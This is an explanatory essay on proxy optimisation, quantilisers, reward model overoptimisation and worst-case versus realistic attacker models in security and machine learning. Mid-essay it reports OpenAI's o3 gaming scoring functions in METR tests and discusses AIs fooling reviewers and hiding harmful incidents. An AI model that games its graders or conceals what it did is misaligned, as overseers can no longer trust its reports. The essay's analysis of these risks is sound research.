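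*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is easy to correct with Bayes's rule. A breeder who knows how often copying mistakes occur can work out the expected value at each score and ignore implausibly high scores. But a breeder who has checked 200 records has an 82% chance of having seen no mistakes. As in Weitzman's climate argument, the answer depends on events too rare to appear in most records. A simple remedy here is to plant the winners again, because a copying mistake is unlikely to affect the same variety twice.

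### Errors that favour bad options

Replanting works because the second error is independent of the first and of the variety. If errors depend on what is measured, repeating the measurement may repeat the error, and the theorems about independent errors no longer apply.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero for every option. Value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Options with values between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with variance 4, and all other options have none. An option can then score 10 by truly having a value of 10, or by being mediocre and getting a large error. The second route is vastly more likely, so however high the threshold, the average value of the selected options never rises much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because mediocre options near the top of the range need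 a slightly smaller error.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance for every option but a heavier tail for worse options. As the threshold rises, the average value of the selected options falls without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, value averages 1 and cannot fall below zero, and large errors are common only for options of very low value. Selecting for scores above 10 leaves an average value of about 0.01 for one choice of error tail and 0.001 for a lighter one. The lighter tail gives the worse result here, the reverse of the rule for independent errors. Whether strong selection is safe depends on which options have large errors as well as how common those errors are.

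A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such errors could arise. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers know the user's original tastes but underestimate how fast they drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on that measure gave the user less than 2% of the satisfaction that the most satisfying version gave. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built the simulation to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

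Nor does the problem require extreme numbers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with only three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | Ordinary probability | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is partly acceptability and partly an irrelevant feature that the third answer happens to have. On ordinary answers the score looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability. To see what optimisation does, we can use an optimiser whose strength is adjustable, as in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). It multiplies each answer's ordinary probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

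| Strength k | Chance of the third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation mainly moves probability from the second answer to the first, while strong optimisation moves it to the third. Hansen and Sargent's imagined adversary changes probabilities by the same formula, but with −u/θ in the exponent, so it favours outcomes that are bad for the decision maker. The optimiser favours only a high score, and it reaches the worst of the three answers because that answer happens to score highest.

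Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument about very capable AI in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A robot with random settings knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it falls over and lies there. A robot that understands the world perfectly but pursues a randomly chosen goal may rearrange everything into a state nobody wants. If the second robot does far worse than the first, a designer who gives a capable agent a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes has to supply an impractically large amount of information to make it safe. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount gives valuable results, which matches the peak in the table.

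The argument depends on the agent maximising its proxy and on nobody correcting the goal along the way. It is a good reason to avoid that combination, but it doesn't show how close any existing system is to it.

### Choosing at random from the best

If strong optimisation is the problem, one remedy is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise way to do this, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her agent, called a quantiliser, starts with a distribution γ over ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under γ.

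In the example with copying mistakes, the top score among a million varieties is almost certainly a mistake, and the variety with that score has an expected value of about 0.1. A variety picked at random from the top 1% averages 1.9. In the example with three answers, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 picks the first answer 96% of the time and the third 4% of the time, for an average acceptability of 0.88, which is higher than the adjustable optimiser reaches at any strength.

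The method comes with a guarantee about harms the proxy leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which can be any function that is never negative. A quantiliser gives no action more than 1/q times its ordinary probability, so

expected cost = Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = ordinary expected cost / q

Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 causes a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. Acting normally then has an expected harm of 0.1. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 10, even if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. A maximiser might choose a disastrous action every time, doing 1,000 units of harm each time.

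This bound covers the worst cost function the adversary can choose with a given average under the ordinary action probabilities, but it averages over the quantiliser's random choice of action. No other method with the same guarantee gets a higher average proxy score. If an agent gave some action more than 1/q times its ordinary probability, the adversary could put all the hidden cost on that action and break the bound. The best the agent can do is therefore to give the highest-ranked actions exactly 1/q times their ordinary probability and the rest none, as a quantiliser does.

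The essay *when to use quantilization* turns this into a way of choosing q. If k is the ordinary expected hidden cost, the guaranteed result is

average proxy score in the top fraction q − k/q

For proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average in the top fraction q is 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is highest at q = √(2k). With k = 0.02, choosing from the top 20% guarantees 0.8, compared with 0.48 for acting normally. If k is 0.5 or more, acting normally is the best choice.

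The essay also shows that the best strategy depends on what the adversary may do. If hidden effects can only be harmful and the harm has no limit, quantilising gives the best guarantee. If the possible harm from any action has a fixed upper limit, simple maximising may be better. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating ordinary behaviour gives any guarantee. Ordinary actions may have great benefits that offset their great harms, and a quantiliser might keep the harms but lose the benefits.

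MIRI notes that repeated decisions are a further weakness. An agent that uses q = 0.1 for six successive decisions can make a particular sequence of actions a million times more likely than usual. If each action does separate harm, the expected total is still at most 10 times the usual. But some harms depend on the combination, as when an agent can afford any one of six purchases but would be ruined by making them all. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but the agent can then be much less selective about each step.

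*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantiliser becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful than the system it imitates, and that the extra computation may not be worth it. The guarantee weakens in proportion to 1/q, but the benefit doesn't change in the same proportion. In the example with three answers, lowering q from 1 to 0.5 removes the second answer entirely, while the chance of the third rises only from 2% to 4%. Lowering q to 0.02 leaves only the third answer. Whether a useful middle setting exists depends on the task, and finding it requires some idea of the hidden costs.

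### Scores in AI training

Companies commonly train language models with a reward model, which is a learned proxy for human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of taking this optimisation too far. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's rating of the answers rose and then fell.

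When they generated n answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the change in the large model's rating followed the curve

d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the relative entropy between the optimised answers and the original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The rating peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the gain has gone. Gao and his co-authors warned against extrapolating these curves. They didn't think their models were capable of manipulating a proxy deliberately, and expected that the curves might fail for models that were.

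Developers usually try to prevent over-optimisation by subtracting a penalty proportional to the relative entropy, which keeps the trained model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the original model's answers earn a reward above x with probability 1/x², so the probability of a reward above a million is one in a trillion. A trained model that raises this probability to one in 100,000 increases the average reward by at least 10, with a relative entropy of only about 0.00015. Nearly all its answers are unchanged, so it is hardly more useful in practice.

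Kwa and colleagues then tested two publicly available reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. A direct search for high-scoring text didn't find enormous rewards either. This leaves over-optimisation unexplained, because it shouldn't occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. They think the likely explanation is that errors and value are not independent. Text that gets an undeserved high score may tend to have features that people dislike. They also allow that a better search might have found heavy tails, or that the reward models in the 2022 experiments might have had them.

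In more recent systems, a program often computes the score by running the model's code. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% on another, broader set. METR thought this was partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. The same model can therefore game the scoring rarely or often depending on the test, and neither figure is a good estimate for a new task.

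### Should we assume the worst about AI?

Some researchers think safety plans for advanced AI should assume that whatever can go wrong will. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in 2021 that people who say this often fail to distinguish between several reasons for it.

We may get a bad outcome because something is optimising against us or because most of the available options are bad. If an AI wants to get a harmful plan past ten human reviewers, it will look for one that fools them, so it doesn't help that few plans would. Training, by contrast, might produce a badly behaved AI simply because most of the systems it could produce behave badly, so the proportion of safe systems matters. If half were safe, there would be about a 50% chance of getting a safe one, whereas an opponent choosing among them would always pick an unsafe one.

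Selection by a flawed score fits neither description exactly. In the example with three answers, nobody wants the bad answer and it makes up only 2% of ordinary answers, but the strongest optimiser always picks it. Counting the bad options therefore can't show that a search is safe. But the search is more predictable than an opponent, because it doesn't tend to pick harmful options that score badly. To estimate the risk, we need to know how the harmful options score.

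Shlegeris's other reasons for planning around the worst case don't depend on expecting it. A cryptographer may assume that someone reads every message because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. If a project faces 100 independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. People also tend to be too optimistic about their plans. Finally, if the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, a little extra progress helps about 25 times as much when the odds are even as when the chance of failure is 1%. People should therefore prepare for a world where the odds are closer to even, which is worse than expected if they consider disaster unlikely and better than expected if they consider it almost certain.

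Steinhardt replied that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible. He was more optimistic that assumptions based on experiments with current systems would still hold for much more capable ones. He has used worst-case assumptions in much of his own research, and he advised care in choosing which parts of a problem to apply them to. Another commenter pointed out that whether a problem can be solved in the worst case depends on the goal. Good predictions are impossible in the worst case, by the no-free-lunch theorem, but low regret is achievable. Not being deliberately harmed by one's own robot might be a similarly modest goal, though nobody knows whether it is feasible.

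Other critics question whether there would be an opponent at all. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't build an agent that seeks high marks from a grader, because such an agent has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. An agent that cares about the task has no such reason, since it would judge a plan that only looks good to be a bad one. Quintin Pope objected in 2023 to treating alignment (getting an AI to want what its designers intend) as a branch of computer security. He argued that security engineers face attackers whatever they do, while an AI becomes an opponent only if its training has already gone wrong.

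These are good objections to assuming an opponent from the start, but they don't show that training will produce agents of the kind Turner describes. METR's results are some evidence that it doesn't do so reliably. Training that rewards high scores can also favour behaviour that exploits the grader before the system has anything like a wish to exploit it.

When an AI causes harm, its behaviour is some evidence of whether it was acting as an opponent or just took its search for a solution too far. If it damages a system while pursuing its task and doesn't try to hide this, it looks more like a search that went too far, though the system's owners bear the damage either way.

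A handful of cases without concealment would be weak evidence about how often models conceal what they do. Even if 53% of harmful incidents involved concealment, four independent incidents would all lack it about 5% of the time. Investigators are also less likely to discover incidents that a model has hidden.

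## Do real attackers behave like the worst-case attacker?

It is still unclear whether AI systems will act as opponents, but computer security has had human opponents for decades, so it is the best place to compare the imagined attacker with real ones. Security engineers start from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can do. In the strictest model, the attacker knows every way into a system and keeps trying until one works. The computer scientist Fred Schneider wrote in 2011 that "a secure system must defend against all possible attacks", including those the defender doesn't know about.

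### Why security advice piles up

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that people who reason this way can't find out which precautions are unnecessary. The argument in Herley (2016), *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, has four steps:

1. A break-in shows that a system is insecure. A year without one doesn't show that the system is secure, because the break-in may come later.
2. To refute the claim that a precaution is necessary for security, someone would have to find a system that is secure without it.
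3. No observation can show that a system is secure, so no observation can refute the claim.
4. A newly discovered attack can therefore justify adding a precaution, but no discovery can justify dropping one, and the list only grows.

Suppose a website tells customers that a safe password must have more than six characters. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The website can reply that nobody has guessed it yet, and it could give the same reply after fifty years.

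A list of security measures that only grows can become impossible to follow. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a leak at one site from exposing the others. But if it is also necessary, someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords must remember 4,525 random bits: 4,000 for the passwords and 525 to match them to the accounts. Herley compares this to memorising 1,362 digits of pi.

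Experience can show that a threat model is too optimistic, but not that it is too pessimistic. One successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient. For example, if cryptographers assume that attackers cannot solve some problem quickly, a fast solution proves them wrong. But no observation can disprove the assumption that attackers will get hold of a file of passwords.

Someone could test the weaker claim that a precaution improves security by comparing people who take it with people who don't. If the two groups fare equally well, supporters can still argue that the precaution helps only when an attack comes, just as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Rare attacks are also hard to measure. If an attack hits one user in a million each year and a precaution halves the risk, a one-year study with five million people in each group would find, on average, 5 victims without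 the precaution and 2.5 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Herley proposes stating in advance when a precaution should make a visible difference, and giving up the claim if it doesn't.

Herley's argument applies to claims that something bad will happen at an unspecified time. Claims about rates are easier to test. If accounts like his had a 20% chance of a break-in each year, he would have had only a 3.5% chance of going fifteen years without one. His one account is almost no evidence against a rate of 1%, but a company with millions of accounts could measure the rate. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he said that experts had given a lot of wrong advice about passwords and had taken decades to find out.

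### Why most possible attacks never happen

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, argue that we should judge a model by its predictions, however reasonable its assumptions seem. If everyone faced an attacker who tried everything, people who ignored most security advice would lose their accounts almost at once, but most of them aren't regularly harmed. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) points out that there aren't enough attackers for the worst-case model to be true of everyone. Even two million attackers would be outnumbered 1,000 to one by two billion internet users.

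Criminals who want money also need their attacks to pay on average:

average gain per attack > average cost per attack

The average gain is taken over all attempts, including failed ones, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of guessing that a bank password is the name of the customer's dog. Such guesses would open a few accounts, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

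Profitable victims are hard to find when they are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it. Most people who would be profitable victims escape because attackers can't tell who they are.

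Getting money out is also difficult. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit people to pass the money on by irreversible means, and each recruit is useful only once or twice. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

These limits apply to criminals who choose victims in bulk. A jealous former partner who wants to read one person's email, or a government that wants one company's secrets, doesn't need to make a profit and already knows whom to attack. For their targets, the strict threat model is much more accurate.

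### How strong does a password need to be?

Even a determined attacker faces practical limits, which can make extra protection useless. *Pushing on String* (Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2016) compares two ways of guessing passwords. An attacker who enters guesses on a website's login page can try at most about 10⁶ per account. An attacker who has stolen the site's file of scrambled passwords can test guesses on private machines, and will try at least about 10¹⁴.

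There are about 309 million possible passwords of six random lowercase letters, and 209 billion of eight. Both kinds will probably survive guessing at the login page, but neither will survive if an attacker steals the password file. The two extra letters make the password 676 times harder to guess without changing the outcome of either attack. Ten random letters allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ passwords, which is just enough to make a difference if the file is stolen.

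On a company's network, the weakest passwords matter most. The three researchers estimate that an attacker who controls 10% of the accounts can already reach almost everything. A password rule therefore helps against a stolen password file only if at least 90% of the passwords survive 10¹⁴ guesses. Carnegie Mellon University required passwords of at least eight characters that included four kinds of character, but 48% of them could still be guessed within 10¹⁴ attempts, so the extra effort its users put in didn't prevent the worst case.

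The researchers recommend limiting login attempts and banning common passwords, which add little work for users. A site can also scramble its passwords with a slower method, so a thief can test fewer guesses. The thresholds are rough, and a strong password may still protect someone who uses it on another site. But the strictest rules are justified by the threat of attackers guessing passwords from stolen files, and *An Administrator’s Guide to Internet Password Research*, an earlier guide by the same researchers, found that this had happened in only a minority of recently reported breaches.

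### How many software flaws do attackers use?

Software companies and researchers publish tens of thousands of security flaws a year, so we can count how many of them attackers go on to use. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) reports that VulnCheck, which tracks such attacks, identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4% of the number published in the same six months, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Some of the 495 date from earlier years, so 1.4% is not the share of new flaws that attackers will ever use. The number of published flaws grew 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones grew 10%.

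Official figures show the same pattern. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the number of published flaws rose 105% in a year, while the number added to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. When Microsoft published 1,415 flaws in October 2026, attackers had exploited one of them.

Attackers leave most flaws alone even when attack code exists. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 21,667 flaws in the first half of the year, and about 4,100 of them (19%) had public or working attack code. It found 239 flaws under active attack. Even if all 239 were among the 4,100, attackers would be using only 6% of the flaws with attack code. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), by Microsoft researchers, also finds that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact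 flaws.

An organisation that treats every flaw as equally urgent will therefore spend most of its effort on flaws that no attacker uses. Garrity notes that US government guidance now recommends ranking flaws by risk and fixing some within three days, for example if attackers are already using them or can automate the attack.

The low percentage is less reassuring than it looks, partly because it counts only the attacks that someone noticed. For the same six months, VulnCheck listed 495 exploited flaws, Flashpoint 239 and the US government 82. VulnCheck also runs vulnerable machines as decoys, and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against them. Only 12 of those 61 were on the government's list.

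Small chances also add up, so a company with many unfixed flaws may well have one that attackers will use. If it waits for evidence of an attack, it may act too late. In 23% of VulnCheck's cases, attackers were using the flaw on or before the day it was published. The median delay between publication and known exploitation fell to 80 days, from 120 in 2025. The security company Rapid7 (2026) confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, covers Rapid7's later data and gives a much shorter delay than VulnCheck's. The two companies probably count different sets of flaws.

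### Attacks on machine-learning systems

The worst-case attacker is especially common in research on machine learning. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, for example to get a fraudulent web page past a filter. In research papers, the attacker often knows the whole model and computes its gradient, which measures how each small change to the input would affect the model's error.

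Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for such attacks outside the laboratory. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords) in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

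They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so counting attempts leaves out people's time, which is a large part of the effort.

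The evidence has gaps. Pages that completely fooled the company's detector would not be among its uncertain results, and a public database contains only incidents that someone recognised. When the researchers ask whether real attackers avoid gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." More recent cases also involve simpler methods. VulnCheck listed 28 exploited flaws in AI products for early 2026. Attackers used flaws in one of these products, a tool for building AI applications, to steal login details and install cryptocurrency miners.

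In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can access in their systems. The table shows how many reported that outsiders have the access each kind of attack needs.

| Attack | Access it needs | Share reporting that access |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with full knowledge | The model itself, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
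| Evasion without seeing inside the model | The ability to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Direct tampering with training data | The training data | 6.6% |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |

All six kinds of attack in the survey were possible against some systems, but Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access. Most of the papers they reviewed on tampering with training data assume the attacker controls 10% to 30% of it. Fewer than 11% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might alter it. The survey measured access rather than attacks, and about a quarter of respondents skipped some of the access questions.

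Assuming a powerful attacker is sometimes sensible. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy point out that outsiders can't see the output of a company's intrusion detector, and they found that regular retraining can weaken gradient attacks. Yet in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they test their own designs against an attacker with full knowledge, because a design that survives this attacker should also survive a weaker one. This is a good way to show that a defence is sufficient, but it doesn't show how often a detector will fail in use.

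### An attacker who knows everyone else's data

Privacy researchers have measured the gap between the worst-case attacker and realistic ones more precisely. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, protects each person's record even from an attacker who knows all the others and has unlimited computing power. It works by adding randomness to whatever an organisation publishes. A method is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

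Pr[ result from D is in S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ result from D′ is in S ]

For example, suppose people in a survey give their true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes, so e^ε = 3. An attacker who starts with even odds about someone's true answer can become at most 75% sure of it. In general the limit is

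e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. Researchers often train neural networks with ε = 8, because a smaller ε requires more randomness, which makes the networks less accurate. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which is almost no guarantee.

Real attacks fall well short of that limit. In 2021 Milad Nasr and colleagues built attackers of different strengths against a standard differentially private training method. The strongest, which had powers few real attackers would have, did about as well as the theory allows, so nobody can improve the guarantee without assuming a weaker attacker. Under realistic restrictions, the attacks were much less successful. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues attacked language models trained without differential privacy. In practical settings, their attacks would pick the training text less than 70% of the time when given one text from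 the training data and one from elsewhere.

Tests with realistic attacks can also be too optimistic. In 2024, Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr re-examined five privacy defences that had no formal guarantees. Earlier tests had underestimated the leaks about tenfold, partly because they used weak attacks and averaged over everyone instead of focusing on the people most at risk. None of the five did as well as differentially private training tuned for accuracy, although that training's formal guarantee was too loose to mean anything. The worst-case definition had led to a good method, even though its bound predicted actual leakage poorly.

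Defenders of the strict model also reply that attackers' knowledge grows. The US Census Bureau tested this by attacking its own 2010 tables. It reconstructed individual records and correctly identified 17% of the population by matching them with commercial databases. With names and addresses as accurate as the Bureau's own, the figure rose to 58%. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that many of the reconstructed records would have matched real people by chance. But the Bureau can't withdraw a published table the way a website can replace a weak password, so it still has to consider what attackers will know decades from now.

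For the 2020 census, the U.S. Census Bureau used differential privacy with an ε of about 19.6 for the tables that states use to draw voting districts. At that value, an attacker could in theory become almost certain about a person's record. In practice, the protection depends on whether the added noise stops attackers who know less than the theory assumes.

### From theoretical weakness to real attack

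Pessimists can point to MD5, a function Ronald Rivest designed in 1991 that turns any file into a 128-bit fingerprint. Computers used these fingerprints to check digital signatures. Anyone who could make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint could get the harmless file signed and then substitute the other. Finding such a pair should have taken about 2⁶⁴ attempts.

Hans Dobbertin found a weakness in MD5's central component in 1996, though it didn't yet break the whole function. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced pairs of messages with the same fingerprint. In 2008 researchers used the weakness to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. In 2012 analysts discovered Flame, spyware that used an MD5 forgery to pass as Microsoft software. Marc Stevens found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack.

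A government probably built Flame, so its makers would not have needed to make a profit. They also had better mathematics than the public record suggested, as pessimists tend to assume of attackers. But the public warnings came many years before the known attack. Wang and colleagues described a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a similar hash function, in 2005, and the first pair of files with the same SHA-1 hash appeared in 2017. By then the major browsers were already rejecting certificates that relied on it. A theoretical weakness doesn't show that an attack is imminent, but replacing the function early costs much less than a forgery could.

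### Does AI make more attacks worthwhile?

If high costs protect most people from attack, cheaper attacks would put more of them at risk. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued in May 2025 that AI language models would have this effect. They use a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and preparing the attack

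Suppose preparing an attack costs $50,000 and each victim brings in $2. Attacking a program with 10 million users earns almost $20 million, but attacking one with 10,000 users loses $30,000. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, attacking the smaller program earns $15,000. A small user base would then no longer protect the people who use obscure software.

Carlini and colleagues also expected higher profits per victim. Tailoring an attack takes human time, so criminals have had to choose between a generic attack on millions of people and careful work on one valuable target. A language model could read each victim's files and adjust the demand. In a test on half a million company emails, a conventional tool found about 300 passwords for $1.50, while language models found over 600 for $60 to $100. The extra cost paid off if a password was worth more than 40 cents, and the researchers expected prices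 to fall.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that people find, but Garrity reports that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is about the same as for flaws in general. He concludes that the effect has been "real but modest". This is weak evidence against the prediction, because researchers and companies publish flaws so that others can fix them, while a criminal who finds one with AI has good reason to keep it secret. Garrity's figures also end in June, and attacks often come to light months after a flaw is published.

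Incident data are more direct evidence of how real attackers behave. Townsend (2026) reports in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked from July to September. The true share could be higher, because investigators may not be able to tell when an attacker used AI to prepare.

There is little direct evidence on whether attackers have moved to obscure software. Systems for managing websites accounted for a third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list in early 2026, a larger share than before. Many of these flaws were in WordPress add-ons. This could be the shift that Carlini and colleagues predicted, but Garrity links the growth in such cases since 2024 to security companies cataloguing many more flaws in these add-ons.

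Prices for the most valuable attacks have not collapsed either. The blogger lucavauda notes in *Failure got cheap* that one broker still pays up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone, even though a recent AI model produced a working exploit about three times out of four in one test. Prices for attacks on the best-defended products can stay high even if attacks on other products become much cheaper, and Carlini and colleagues expected the change to reach those other products first.
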